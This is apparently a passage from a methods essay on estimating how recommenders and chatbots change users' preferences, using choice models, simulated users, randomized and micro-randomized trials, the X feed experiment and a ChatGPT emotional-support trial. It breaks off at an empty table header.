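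Learning what people would prefer requires two familiar conditions. Which texts a person sees must be unrelated to her preferences, at least among people with the same recorded traits, and every combination of prompt and responses must have had some chance of reaching her. No dataset can literally meet the second condition, since most texts appear only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar weaken it by assuming that a limited set of features, such as topic, tone and accuracy, determines how much people like a response. They then need only every combination of features to be possible.

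Even that may fail. In one experiment, researchers varied how closely two features, truthfulness and following instructions, were correlated in the training data, then tested reward models on pairs where the link was reversed. Models trained on data where the features were unrelated predicted 64.5% of the preferences correctly, compared with 57.8% for models trained on data where the correlation was 0.9. In the full dataset from which the researchers drew the examples, the correlation was 0.63.

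Their main case study uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset with two parts. In the first, people wrote requests for help and judged which response was more helpful. In the second, they tried to provoke harmful responses and judged which was less harmful. The researchers wanted to predict what someone who cares about helpfulness would prefer on prompts from the second part, and what someone who cares about avoiding harm would prefer on prompts from the first. The original data contain no such cases, so they used a version with artificial labels added by other researchers.

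They trained three kinds of reward model and gave each one the judge's objective as an input. When the objective completely determined the type of prompt, as in the original data, all three did well on familiar combinations of objective and prompt type. On new combinations, their accuracy fell to just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved when the training data included some mismatched cases. The best of the three was trained to ignore features of the text that revealed the judge's objective, and it helped most when the confounding was strong.

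These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers could see everyone's objective. Developers usually can't, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge. They suggest asking people to explain their choices or using information about their past behavior. Their gold standard is to assign prompts and responses at random to a representative group of people.

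They also treat a person's objective as a fixed trait. If she has used a chatbot every day for a year, its earlier answers may have changed what she asks for and what she now considers a good answer. Her objective then plays the same role as the click in the example with two videos. A developer who compares only people with the same current objective would exclude from the estimate any influence the chatbot had by changing their objectives. To measure that influence with the g-formula, the developer would need to know what she wanted at each stage of the year, not just at the end.

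## Preferences inferred through a model of the mind

Suppose a company has avoided every problem in the last section. It logged all its inputs and chose at random with known odds, so it can work out how often users would have clicked on political videos under the baseline. It still doesn't know what they would have preferred, because a log records only choices.

To infer a trajectory of preferences from clicks, a developer needs two models. One is a *choice model*, an assumed rule that links preferences to the probability of each choice. The other describes how preferences change over time, depending on what a person sees and does. Nobody can check either model directly against a log, because both involve preferences, which the log doesn't record.

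### One change in behavior, several explanations

The usual choice model is the *logit*. It assumes that people tend to pick the option they value most but sometimes pick another. For a choice between a political video and a football video, the rule is:

log-odds of choosing politics = (value of politics − value of football) / randomness

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of picking politics divided by the chance of picking football. If randomness is close to zero, our user nearly always picks the video she values more, and if it is very large, she picks each video about half the time.

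In January, when the app offers her one video of each kind, she picks the political one 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1. By December she picks it 88% of the time, which is log-odds of 2. The gap between the values she places on the two subjects may have doubled from 1 to 2 while randomness stayed at 1, which would mean her taste for politics has grown. But the gap may also have stayed at 1 while randomness halved to 0.5. In that case she likes both subjects as much as before and picks her favorite more reliably, perhaps because the app now shows previews and she makes fewer mistakes.

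Both explanations fit her choices equally well, but they can predict different behavior without the app. Suppose she would then choose from a list with no previews. If her taste has changed and the change lasts, she will still pick politics 88% of the time. If the previews caused the increase, she will go back to 73%.

Her other choices may help. If she has become less random in general, she should also choose more consistently between cooking and football, whereas a new taste for politics would not affect those choices. This works only if she is equally random about everything. Even then, if all the gaps between her tastes had doubled, analysts could not distinguish that from halved randomness using any set of choices. They often avoid the problem by fixing randomness at 1. This is harmless when they only want to predict choices in the same setting, but it makes any change in randomness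 look like a change in preferences.

Her beliefs may have changed instead. If she now thinks the election will decide whether her rent goes up, she will watch more political videos even though she cares about the same things as before.

She may also be paying attention to different things. Suppose the recommender puts politics first, and 56% of the time she takes the first video without looking at the other. If she otherwise chooses as she did in January, she picks politics 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.73 = 88% of the time.

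| What changed during the year | Chance of choosing politics now | Chance once the system is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste for politics | 88% | 88%, if the taste lasts |
| How randomly she chooses | 88% | 73%, without the previews |
| What she believes about the election | 88% | 88% until she changes her mind, then 73% |
| What she notices | 88% | 73%, if she looks at both videos again |

The company could test some of these explanations by shuffling the list to see whether position matters, or by asking her what she believes about rents. But all four things could have changed a little, and separating them would take many such tests and further assumptions about how they combine.

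Another option is to stop separating preferences from beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues (2024) use a single "cognitive state" that includes all three, along with anything else that affects how a person evaluates what the system does. A developer who wants to know whether a system changed this state doesn't need to decide whether the user has a new taste or a new belief. But correcting a user's false belief then counts as the same kind of change as giving her a craving. The developer also still needs a choice model, because randomness and attention can affect what she picks without affecting how she evaluates it.

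### Any behavior fits any preference

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how far this ambiguity extends. The paper describes a person by a *reward function*, which scores every action in every situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner contains all her reasoning, including biases and mistakes. The paper assumes an observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so more data on her behavior would not help.

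Even then, any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because some possible planner ignores the reward function and produces exactly that behavior. Our user might hate political video and have a planner that makes her watch it anyway.

The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function, and find that three useless explanations are among the simplest:

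- She wants nothing at all, and her planner just produces the behavior we see.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and her planner is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and her planner always picks the worst option.

Each one is only slightly longer than a description of her behavior, which any correct explanation has to reproduce. They also prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, in which she has the opposite preferences.

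They argue that a realistic explanation would be longer, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce that difference. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the results about length depend on using a reasonable programming language.

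People regularly judge each other's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The assumptions easily rule out the possibility that a user wants the opposite of everything she does. They are less helpful for deciding whether her behavior changed because of a new taste, a new belief or a shorter attention span, since all three are common.

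A poker example in the same paper gives two sensible explanations of one action that imply opposite preferences. Alice has a hand that only four tens can beat, and she calls although Bob has been betting confidently. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which make four tens unlikely. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

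They also apply their framework to manipulation. Imagine a switch that records whether an AI system has influenced someone. When it is off, she behaves normally. When it is on, she does whatever would maximize some other reward function. An observer who knows her behavior in both cases can still explain it in three ways:

- She is rational in both cases, and the influence changed what she wants.
- She wants the same things in both cases, and the influence overrode her behavior.
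- The influence overrode her reasoning but happened to make her do what she would want in that situation.

For our user, "off" is the year without the recommender and "on" is the year with it. Even if we could watch her live through both, we would learn how the system changed her behavior but could still disagree about whether it changed her preferences.

### Replaying one user's history

Any method therefore has to assume something about how people choose. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues assumed a choice model and tried to learn the rest from logs. They considered learning the choice model as well, but the standard algorithm requires knowing how many dimensions the hidden user state has and assumes that the state changes linearly. Their method has five steps:

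1. **Hidden state.** Each user has a state that includes her preferences. Her next state depends on her current one and on the list of videos she sees.
2. **Choice model.** A version of the logit gives the chance of each pick. It depends on how much she values that type of video, how common it is in the list, and how randomly she chooses. The developer has to supply the randomness.
3. **Movement of preferences.** A neural network reads her history and estimates her current preferences. The choice model turns this estimate into a prediction of her next pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the real picks. At no point does the network see anyone's true preferences.
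4. **Initial preferences.** Another network works backward from her later picks to what she liked on the first day.
5. **Replay.** A third network starts from those initial preferences. The baseline policy supplies a list, the model simulates a pick, and the network updates her preferences. This repeats to the end of the period, and the method averages many such runs.

The fourth step also has to include her first pick, which the network doesn't see. If u₀ stands for her initial preferences, Bayes' rule gives:

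P(u₀ | all picks) ∝ P(first pick | u₀) × P(u₀ | later picks)

If our user first picked a football video and then watched cooking for weeks, the estimate gives weight to both facts.

Logs don't contain the history a user would have had under another policy, so the developer can't train the third network on examples of the histories it has to predict. Carroll and colleagues instead train it to reconstruct each user's real history from her estimated initial preferences, and hope that what it learns will apply to other policies.

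This method also recovers only the user's preferences on the first day, while the formula in the section on baselines used the whole user state. The replay would therefore start from the same point for two users who liked the same things but differed in how easily they form habits. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimates less accurate.

They also admit that several beliefs about a user's preferences can lead to the same choices, so the data may not identify the correct one. They report that this wasn't a problem in their experiments, because requiring the network to express its estimate as a mixture of bell curves on a circle was enough to produce good answers. But the simulated users' preferences were points on a circle, so the network had been given the right kind of shape. They also made all preferences the same length and told the method how random users' choices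 were, which removes the ambiguity between strong tastes and low randomness. Nobody could supply that information for a real platform.

The method's estimates stayed close to the best possible ones when it was given somewhat wrong figures for randomness, though larger errors did more damage. The wrong figures also made its predictions of users' choices worse, so a developer might notice the mistake, but could not notice one that left the predictions unchanged.

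### The test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. They used 7,500 to train the networks and the rest to check them.

The policies that generated these histories were close to random. In half of the histories, the policy chose lists at random from a set in which each list mostly contained one type of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time and otherwise picked from the same set. The paper calls half of the data "goal-directed", but neither policy, as described, responds to the user. The logs therefore lacked the confounding that arises when a system reacts to the person it is changing.

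The even mix is also exactly what their baseline, a random recommender, would show. By chance, about 540 of the 10,000 histories should have followed the baseline from start to finish. The researchers wanted a baseline similar to policies the platform had already used. That is a reasonable case to study, but predicting preferences under such a baseline is much easier than predicting them without the system.

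The experiments also didn't test the full replay. Since the random recommender shows everyone the same mix whatever they pick, the researchers trained the network to estimate baseline preferences directly. With an older recommender as the baseline, they would have had to simulate each pick and the system's response to it.

The researchers had written the simulated users themselves, so they could compare the method's estimates with the truth. They took the videos users chose on each recommender and scored it by how much those users would have valued the videos with the preferences they would have developed under the random recommender. All four recommenders in the table optimized for long-run engagement, and the researchers penalized two of them for moving users' preferences away from their initial and baseline values.

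| Recommender | Score with true dynamics | Score by the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true simulated users, no penalty | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Trained on the true simulated users, with penalty | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Trained on the learned model, with penalty | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The learned model correctly ranked both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones, but it reversed the order of the two penalized ones, which were nearly tied. That ranking might be good enough for a company deciding whether to penalize its recommender.

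The scores themselves were much less accurate for the unpenalized recommenders. Judged by their baseline preferences, users would on balance have disliked what these recommenders picked, but the model's scores imply that they would have liked it. In the first pair, the model also underestimated the penalized recommender's advantage, putting it at 1.83 instead of 5.66. The scores would badly mislead a regulator who wanted to know how far a recommender had moved people, or whether it had moved them past a set limit. The errors were largest for the recommenders that moved users furthest from their baseline preferences, which are the ones a regulator would worry about most.

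The experiment shows that the method can recover preferences from choices alone when people choose as it assumes and the data are varied enough. A method that failed under these conditions would have little chance with real users. But the experiment isn't evidence about real people, and Carroll and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the results would carry over. They expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world too, and the method might need far more data to capture this. They also question the assumption that people have fixed preferences behind their choices, citing psychological work on how actions can create preferences as well as reveal them.

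### Why accurate predictions are not enough

Carroll and colleagues suggest that, for real users, a developer could gain confidence in a model by checking how well it predicts their behavior. This check is reasonable for a new policy that resembles the old ones, but it provides little support for a prediction of what users would prefer without the system.

The election from the last section shows why. Suppose that users' log-odds of choosing politics rose from 1 to 2 over the year, and that everyone saw about the same amount of political video. One model can attribute the rise to the recommendations and another to the election, yet both can predict the same choices throughout the year, even for users held out for testing. But the first model implies that without the recommender, users would have ended the year choosing politics 73% of the time, while the second implies 88%.

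If the recommender had varied the amount of political video at random, the developer could probably reject one of these models. But the remaining model might accurately predict what happens when users see half as many political videos and still be wrong about what happens when they spend the year reading newspapers.

Errors can also build up during a replay, because the model treats its own simulated picks as history. If it slightly overestimates how much one political video raises a person's interest, it will simulate too many political picks, and these will raise her simulated interest further. Testing only whether the model can predict her next pick from her real history won't reveal this buildup.

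A better test is whether a model can predict what happens when the policy changes. *AlignUSER* (2026) trains language models to imitate users and compares them with 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform. Each experiment compared several recommendation strategies, and the paper checks whether simulated users visit more pages under the same strategies as real users did. This tests the right kind of prediction, but every strategy was a recommender, so none of the comparisons show what users do without one. Counting pages also doesn't require inferring preferences.

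### People simulated by language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people think and behave, so some researchers hope that these models contain a usable model of the mind. They describe a person to a language model and ask it to predict how she would respond to a message or a question. If this worked, a developer could simulate our user with and without the recommender and compare the two.

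Several recent studies have tested this idea against experiments on real people. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) found that language models reproduced the direction of several effects in a survey experiment but did not consistently reproduce their size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that simulations gave significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in human samples, depending on the model.

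In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) asked whether a simulation that imitates people's answers well also predicts how an intervention changes those answers. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. One intervention told people how many scientists agree about climate change, and another asked them to write a letter to future generations. The experiment then measured participants' belief in climate change, their support for climate policies, and how much of a tedious task they would do to have trees planted.

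Li and Ji gave three language models a profile of each participant, including age, country, education and political views, and the text of any intervention that person had received. The models then predicted the person's answers. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two standard regressions to human data. All outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Language models | Regressions | Ratio of average errors |
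|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in a person's answer | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 1.07 |
| Average error in an intervention's effect | 8.7 to 9.4 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points | 2.10 |

The language models predicted people's answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting the effects were twice as large. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10, so a developer who saw that a simulation gave realistic answers in one country would learn almost nothing about how well it predicted effects there.

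Making the model's answers more realistic could make its estimates of an intervention's effects less accurate. Li and Ji tested several prompts on people who had received no intervention, as a developer without experimental results would have to do. The prompt that produced the most accurate answers showed the model six similar people and their real responses. When they used this prompt on the full experiment, errors in the estimated effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 points to 44.2, even though the six examples came from people who had received the same intervention.

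Part of the problem was that GPT-4o-mini seems to have greatly overstated how much people act on their beliefs. Belief in climate change and effort on the task had a correlation of 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in the model's simulated answers. A simulated user of a video app might likewise watch what she says she values, when a real user often doesn't.

The study covered only climate change, and its three models were small and well behind the best available now. Larger models may do better, but a developer would have to show this by comparing their predicted effects with real experiments, because realistic answers were a poor guide to whether the predicted effects were accurate.

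All these results concern averages. To show how our user's own preferences would have developed, a simulation also has to capture how she differs from other people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this with "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, they asked the twins and the real people the same questions. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for models given only demographic facts such as age, income and political party.

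The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy where random answers score 0.629 and perfect answers score 1. Models given only the demographic facts scored 0.746, not significantly different from the twins, and models given no information about the person scored 0.734. The questions were also easier than ours, because the twins only had to predict how people would answer now, and the researchers could check by asking them.

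## What randomized data can recover

A company that doesn't trust simulated users can experiment on real ones. Suppose it flips a coin for each new user at signup to assign her to the recommender or a baseline, and surveys everyone three times during the year. The figures in the table are invented, and the last row matches the 60/40 trial from earlier.

| Months since joining | With the taste, on the recommender | With the taste, on the baseline | Difference |
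|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 31% | 4 points |
| 6 | 46% | 35% | 11 points |
| 12 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The company assigned the policies at random, so each difference is the average effect of putting people on the recommender for that long. The company doesn't need a model of how people choose or how the recommender reacts to them. The recommender's reactions to each user throughout the year are part of the policy the company is testing.

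The baseline column gives the population's average trajectory without the recommender at three points in time. It doesn't show what would happen in the second year or under a policy the company didn't test, such as a chronological feed.

To predict the effects of untested policies, the company would need a set of candidate models of its users. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* describes a procedure for narrowing such a set. Researchers repeatedly run an experiment on which the remaining candidates disagree, discard those that predicted the wrong result, and stop when no experiment within a set resource limit can separate the rest. The remaining models correctly predict every experiment within that limit, provided the true model was on the original list. It is hard to imagine a list complete enough to ensure this for human taste. When the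 researchers tested the procedure on image classifiers that worked in a way no candidate allowed for, some of the guarantees were false and nothing in the procedure revealed it.

If the company randomizes people who joined years ago, the trial shows how their tastes would develop, on average, if they switched to the baseline today, not how their tastes would have developed if they had used it from their first day.

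### Averages for groups

The company can make the same comparison among users who share a trait it recorded before the trial, such as age. Suppose the difference among users under 25 is 30 points. Like the average for all users, this figure doesn't show whether a particular 22-year-old who has the taste would have had it anyway.

More detailed groups narrow the range of possible answers about her, but each one contains fewer people. Sun and Zhang show that estimates of the range are most fragile where the two policies give nearly the same result. Suppose the recommender changes nobody, half of all users have the taste either way, and the company splits its users into 1,000 groups, each with 20 people on each policy. For each group, the company subtracts the share who have the taste under the other policy from the share who have it under the recommender. It takes the result as the minimum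 share who acquired the taste from the recommender, counting negative results as zero. These minimums would average about 6% by chance alone.

People who agree to join a trial may also differ from other users. Suppose the recommender's effect is 10 points for younger users and 2 for older ones. If 80% of the participants are young, the trial shows an average effect of 8.4 points. If only 30% of the platform's users are young, reweighting the trial results to match the platform's age mix gives an average effect of 4.4 points. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues, 2019) sets out when this reweighting works. The company must have recorded every trait that affects both who joins and how their tastes develop, and every type of user must have had some chance of taking part.

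Taking part in a study can affect its outcome. Dahabreh and colleagues cite an experiment in which everyone took a placebo, but researchers asked only a random half for consent first. The half who weren't asked rated the pill a better sleeping aid than the others did. Similarly, asking someone every few months how much she likes politics may make her think about it more.

### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

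*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured people's preferences before and after 28 days of chatbot use. Working with OpenAI, the researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, and to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice.

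On the first and last days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human or both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 | Would choose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
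| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's answers on day 1 and found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.4). The odds were 2.25 times as high for people who could discuss anything.

The trial is designed to identify the average difference, on day 28, between two ways of using ChatGPT. It doesn't identify what people would have preferred without AI, because every participant used ChatGPT. The overall rise from 25.4% to 31.9% may partly reflect whatever else happened that month. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) raises the same problem with the trial's findings on loneliness. The non-personal group could stand in for people without AI only if a month of non-personal conversations with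 ChatGPT has no effect on whom people want to confide in. Nearly half of the participants were already using ChatGPT at least a few times a week before the trial, so we can learn more from it about how existing users' preferences will change than about how preferences change from the first day of use.

Dropout is a further concern. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, Shi and colleagues analyzed 981, excluding those who missed surveys or daily tasks or used the chatbot too little. On day 1, the personal group was already 11.4 points more likely than the non-personal group to choose AI. If the three groups were about the same size, chance would produce a gap this large between these two in about one in a thousand trials. Perhaps people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to leave the personal group. Adjusting for day 1 answers helps, but the people who stayed may also have been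 more ready to change.

### Randomizing at every step

Shi and colleagues also looked for features of the conversations that might have changed people's preferences. They used language models to classify messages by 13 kinds of behavior, 12 of which predicted whom people chose at the end. For example, people whose feelings ChatGPT validated one standard deviation more often had about twice the odds of choosing AI.

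The researchers randomized the topic but not ChatGPT's replies, so this comparison has the same problem as an ordinary log. ChatGPT can validate feelings only when someone expresses them, and a person who shares her feelings with a chatbot may already be warming to it.

A *micro-randomized trial* randomizes the system's action at every step. Each time a user describes a problem, a coin flip would decide whether the chatbot validates her feelings or goes straight to practical advice. Her state can't affect which reply she gets, so it can't confound the comparison of what she does after each kind of reply. One person may also contribute hundreds of coin flips in a month, which makes small effects easier to detect.

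This design identifies short-run effects, such as how much a validating reply changes the chance that a user brings up another personal problem the next day. The estimate averages over the situations that arise when coin flips also decide all the earlier replies. A chatbot that always validates people might put them in different situations, where one more validating reply could have a larger or smaller effect.

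A short-run effect doesn't determine the long-run effect of a whole policy. Suppose one validating reply raises that chance by 2 points the next day. If half of the effect disappears each day, a validating reply every day raises the chance by at most 4 points. If none of it disappears and the effects add up, the rise is 40 points after 20 days. If she gets tired of the validation, the effect may reverse.

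The company can use the trial to measure how quickly the effect of a single reply fades by comparing users a week after the coin flip, although those users also got other randomly chosen replies during that week. To measure directly the effect of always validating people, it would need users whose coin flips all came up the same way, and over a month there would be almost none. Logged data has the same problem, because few users in a log match a baseline throughout.

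The company therefore has to add an assumption. It can assume that effects end after a few days, or that the effects of separate replies add up. It can also assume that its records of a user at any moment contain everything from her past that still matters, and then chain the short-run effects together. This last assumption is doubtful when a preference the company can't observe carries over.

The alternative is to randomize whole policies and wait. A company could do both by assigning each new user to one of two policies for a year and randomizing some of the individual replies within each policy. If the chained short-run effects don't add up to the difference between the policies at the end of the year, at least one of the assumptions used to chain them is wrong.

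### Switching the same person on and off

Doctors sometimes test a drug by giving each patient the drug in one period and a placebo in another, in random order, with a break in between for the drug to wear off. This works for a painkiller that leaves the body within a day, if the patient's pain then returns to its usual level. Each patient is compared with herself, which seems to get around the problem that nobody can live through the same period both with and without the drug.

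A crossover trial, in which each user gets both the recommender and the baseline in random order, fails when preferences persist. Suppose a month on the recommender raises a user's taste for politics from 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and the taste then stays at 60. If she uses the recommender first and the baseline second, she scores 60 after both months, so the recommender seems to have no effect. If she starts on the baseline, she scores 40 and then 60, which gives the correct effect of 20. Randomizing the order and averaging over many users gives 10, half of the true effect. A longer break between the two months doesn't help, because her taste doesn't return to 40 when she stops using the recommender. The company could compare only the first months, but it would then be comparing different people, as in an ordinary trial.

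An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that some political effects do persist. In 2023, X's users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active US users to stay on one of these feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the trial and the rest the algorithmic one.

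Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who didn't, on an index of opinions about policy and current events. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among people who started on the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes.

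Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithm leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they continue to follow after switching it off. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The algorithm was the default, so people who had chosen the chronological feed may have responded to it differently from people who had kept the default.

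If the explanation is right, taking a system away from its current users can have no detectable effect on their views even when the system shaped those views. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. That result shows what happened when the feed changed for existing users, but not what they would have believed if the algorithm had never run.

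Some effects may also take longer to appear than a trial lasts. The X experiment found no significant effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

### Problems that random assignment doesn't solve

Some people ignore their assignment. In the X experiment, 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let the researchers check with a browser extension, 89% were on their assigned feed. Comparing only the people who complied would undo the randomization, since they may differ from the rest. Gauthier and colleagues instead compared everyone by assignment, which measures the effect of telling people to use a feed.

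With further assumptions, a researcher can estimate the effect of using a recommender. Suppose 90% of the people assigned to the recommender use it, compared with 10% of those assigned to the baseline, and the two groups' average tastes differ by 10 points. If assignment affects taste only through use, and nobody would use the recommender only if assigned to the baseline, the average effect on people who would follow either assignment is 10 / (0.9 − 0.1) = 12.5 points. This figure doesn't cover people who would use the recommender, or avoid it, whatever their assignment.

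When people drop out of an experiment, nobody knows what their tastes would have been at the end. Suppose 20% of each group leaves, and among those who stay, 60% of the recommender group and 40% of the baseline group have a particular taste. Depending on the tastes of the people who left, the share of the whole group with that taste could be from 48% to 68% on the recommender and from 32% to 52% on the baseline. The recommender's effect could be anything from −4 to 36 percentage points. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about why people leave. In the X experiment, people who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7%, compared with 20.9%), though Gauthier and colleagues report that this doesn't explain their results.

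A survey can also mislead if the system changes how people interpret the questions. Suppose our user rates her interest in politics as 5 out of 10 when she joins. After a year on the recommender she watches twice as much political video, but she now compares herself with the activists in her feed, so she still answers 5. On the baseline, she would have compared herself with her family and also answered 5, so the trial would show no effect.

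Questions about concrete choices reduce the risk that the two groups use a rating scale differently. Researchers can also check for this by describing a fictional person who watches an hour of political video a week and asking everyone to rate his interest in politics. If people on the recommender rate him lower than people on the baseline do, the groups are probably using the scale differently.

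The ChatGPT trial asked about a choice, but "human" could mean different things to different participants. Shi and colleagues suggest that they may have pictured a friend or a therapist as well as a stranger. If a month of conversations changed whom participants pictured, their answers could change even though they felt the same about everyone they knew. The researchers also note that they don't know whether participants did what they said they would.

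### Adding people's own choices

A randomized trial assigns people to use a system or not, regardless of what they would have chosen. Combining trial data with ordinary logs, which record what people chose, can narrow the range of possible answers about how one person's preferences would have changed without the system.

In the 60/40 trial, the chance that a user with the taste needed the recommender to acquire it was between one third and 1. Suppose that outside the trial, half of all users choose to turn the recommender on, and that a year later 80% of those who turned it on have the taste, compared with 30% of those who left it off.

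We can now work out what would have happened to the people who turned it on if they had been on the baseline. The trial shows that 40% of all users would have the taste on the baseline. The people who leave the recommender off make up half of all users, and 30% of them have the taste, so they account for 15 of those 40 points. The other 25 points must come from the people who turn it on, so half of them would have the taste on the baseline. The same subtraction fills in the other missing figure:

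| | With the taste, on the recommender | With the taste, on the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Users who choose the recommender | 80% | 50% |
| Users who leave it off | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone | 60% | 40% |

If our user chose to turn on the recommender, she belongs in the first row. Between 30% and 50% of the people in that row have the taste only because of the system. Dividing by the 80% who have the taste gives a 37.5% to 62.5% chance that she needed the system to acquire hers. This range is much narrower than the original, and we get it without assuming that the recommender never puts people off politics. We still need to assume that the trial and the log cover the same kinds of people over the same period, and that a recommender affects a user the same way whether she chose it or the company assigned it.

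Researchers can avoid the subtraction by asking people which option they would choose before assigning them to one. Shi and colleagues did this in two other experiments, in which participants talked for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Among participants who had asked for an AI, those who got one were more satisfied than those who got a human, by 1.22 points on a seven-point scale. Among those who had asked for a human, the difference was 0.52 points, also in the AI's favor. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The assignment wasn't perfectly random, because people who waited three minutes without finding a human partner got the AI instead.

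Researchers disagree about whether an analysis of such data has to consider each person's outcomes both with and without the treatment. The disagreement centers on an example that Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl described in 2023, involving a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. In a trial among men, the drug lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points. The trial alone can't show whether the drug kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, so the lower bound on the share of men harmed is 0%. When Mueller and Pearl add data on men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, the lower bound rises to 21%.

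Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, report that Mueller and Pearl use this example to argue for counterfactual reasoning. Someone who looked only at the average effect would give the drug to every man and miss the harm. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the comparison is unfair, because Mueller and Pearl used the data on men's choices only in their counterfactual analysis. The same data reveal the harm in a comparison of ordinary averages, once we separate the men by what they would choose. The figures in the example imply this table:

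| | Share of men | Die with the drug | Die without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the drug | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Would not choose it | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| All men | 100% | 51% | 79% |

The drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would not choose it. These men make up 30% of all men, so the drug harms at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of men. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two approaches always give the same answer about whether there is harm. Combined data show that a treatment harms some people exactly when the same data show that it makes things worse on average, either for those who would choose it or for those who would not.

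In the example, 21% is also the upper bound, so the combined data determine the exact share of men harmed. Sarvet and Stensrud trace this to a hidden determinism in which every man who would take the drug would die without it, and every man who would refuse it would die if he took it. They note that the men's choices therefore always avoid certain death. Drawing on work by Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, they show that combined data give an exact figure only when each of the two groups has an outcome that is certain under at least one of the treatments. None of the percentages in our recommender example is 0 or 100, so the combined data still give a range.

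Sarvet and Stensrud's reply seems sufficient for a company deciding who should get a recommender, because the company can ask people what they would choose and act on the group averages. But we can still only give a range as the answer to the question about our user's own taste.

*Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) shows how to calculate the narrowest possible range of answers from any mix of experiments and logs. The variables must take a limited number of values, and the researcher must know which variables can affect which others. The method extends Balke and Pearl's sorting of people into types, and finds the highest and lowest answers that fit all the data. The calculation can grow exponentially, so the paper also provides an approximation. Trajectories are especially demanding. If we record a yes-or-no taste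 each month under two policies, there are 4 possible pairs of histories after one month and almost 17 million after twelve.

The table below shows what each kind of data can determine about the four targets from the section on baselines. It covers measured outcomes, such as survey answers or choices. Inferring preferences from these outcomes requires a choice model. The table leaves out the path-specific objective because no experiment removes a recanting witness. "Identified" means identifiable with unlimited data, full compliance and no dropout.

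| Target quantity | Ordinary logs | One-time randomization | Randomization at every step | Trial combined with people's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
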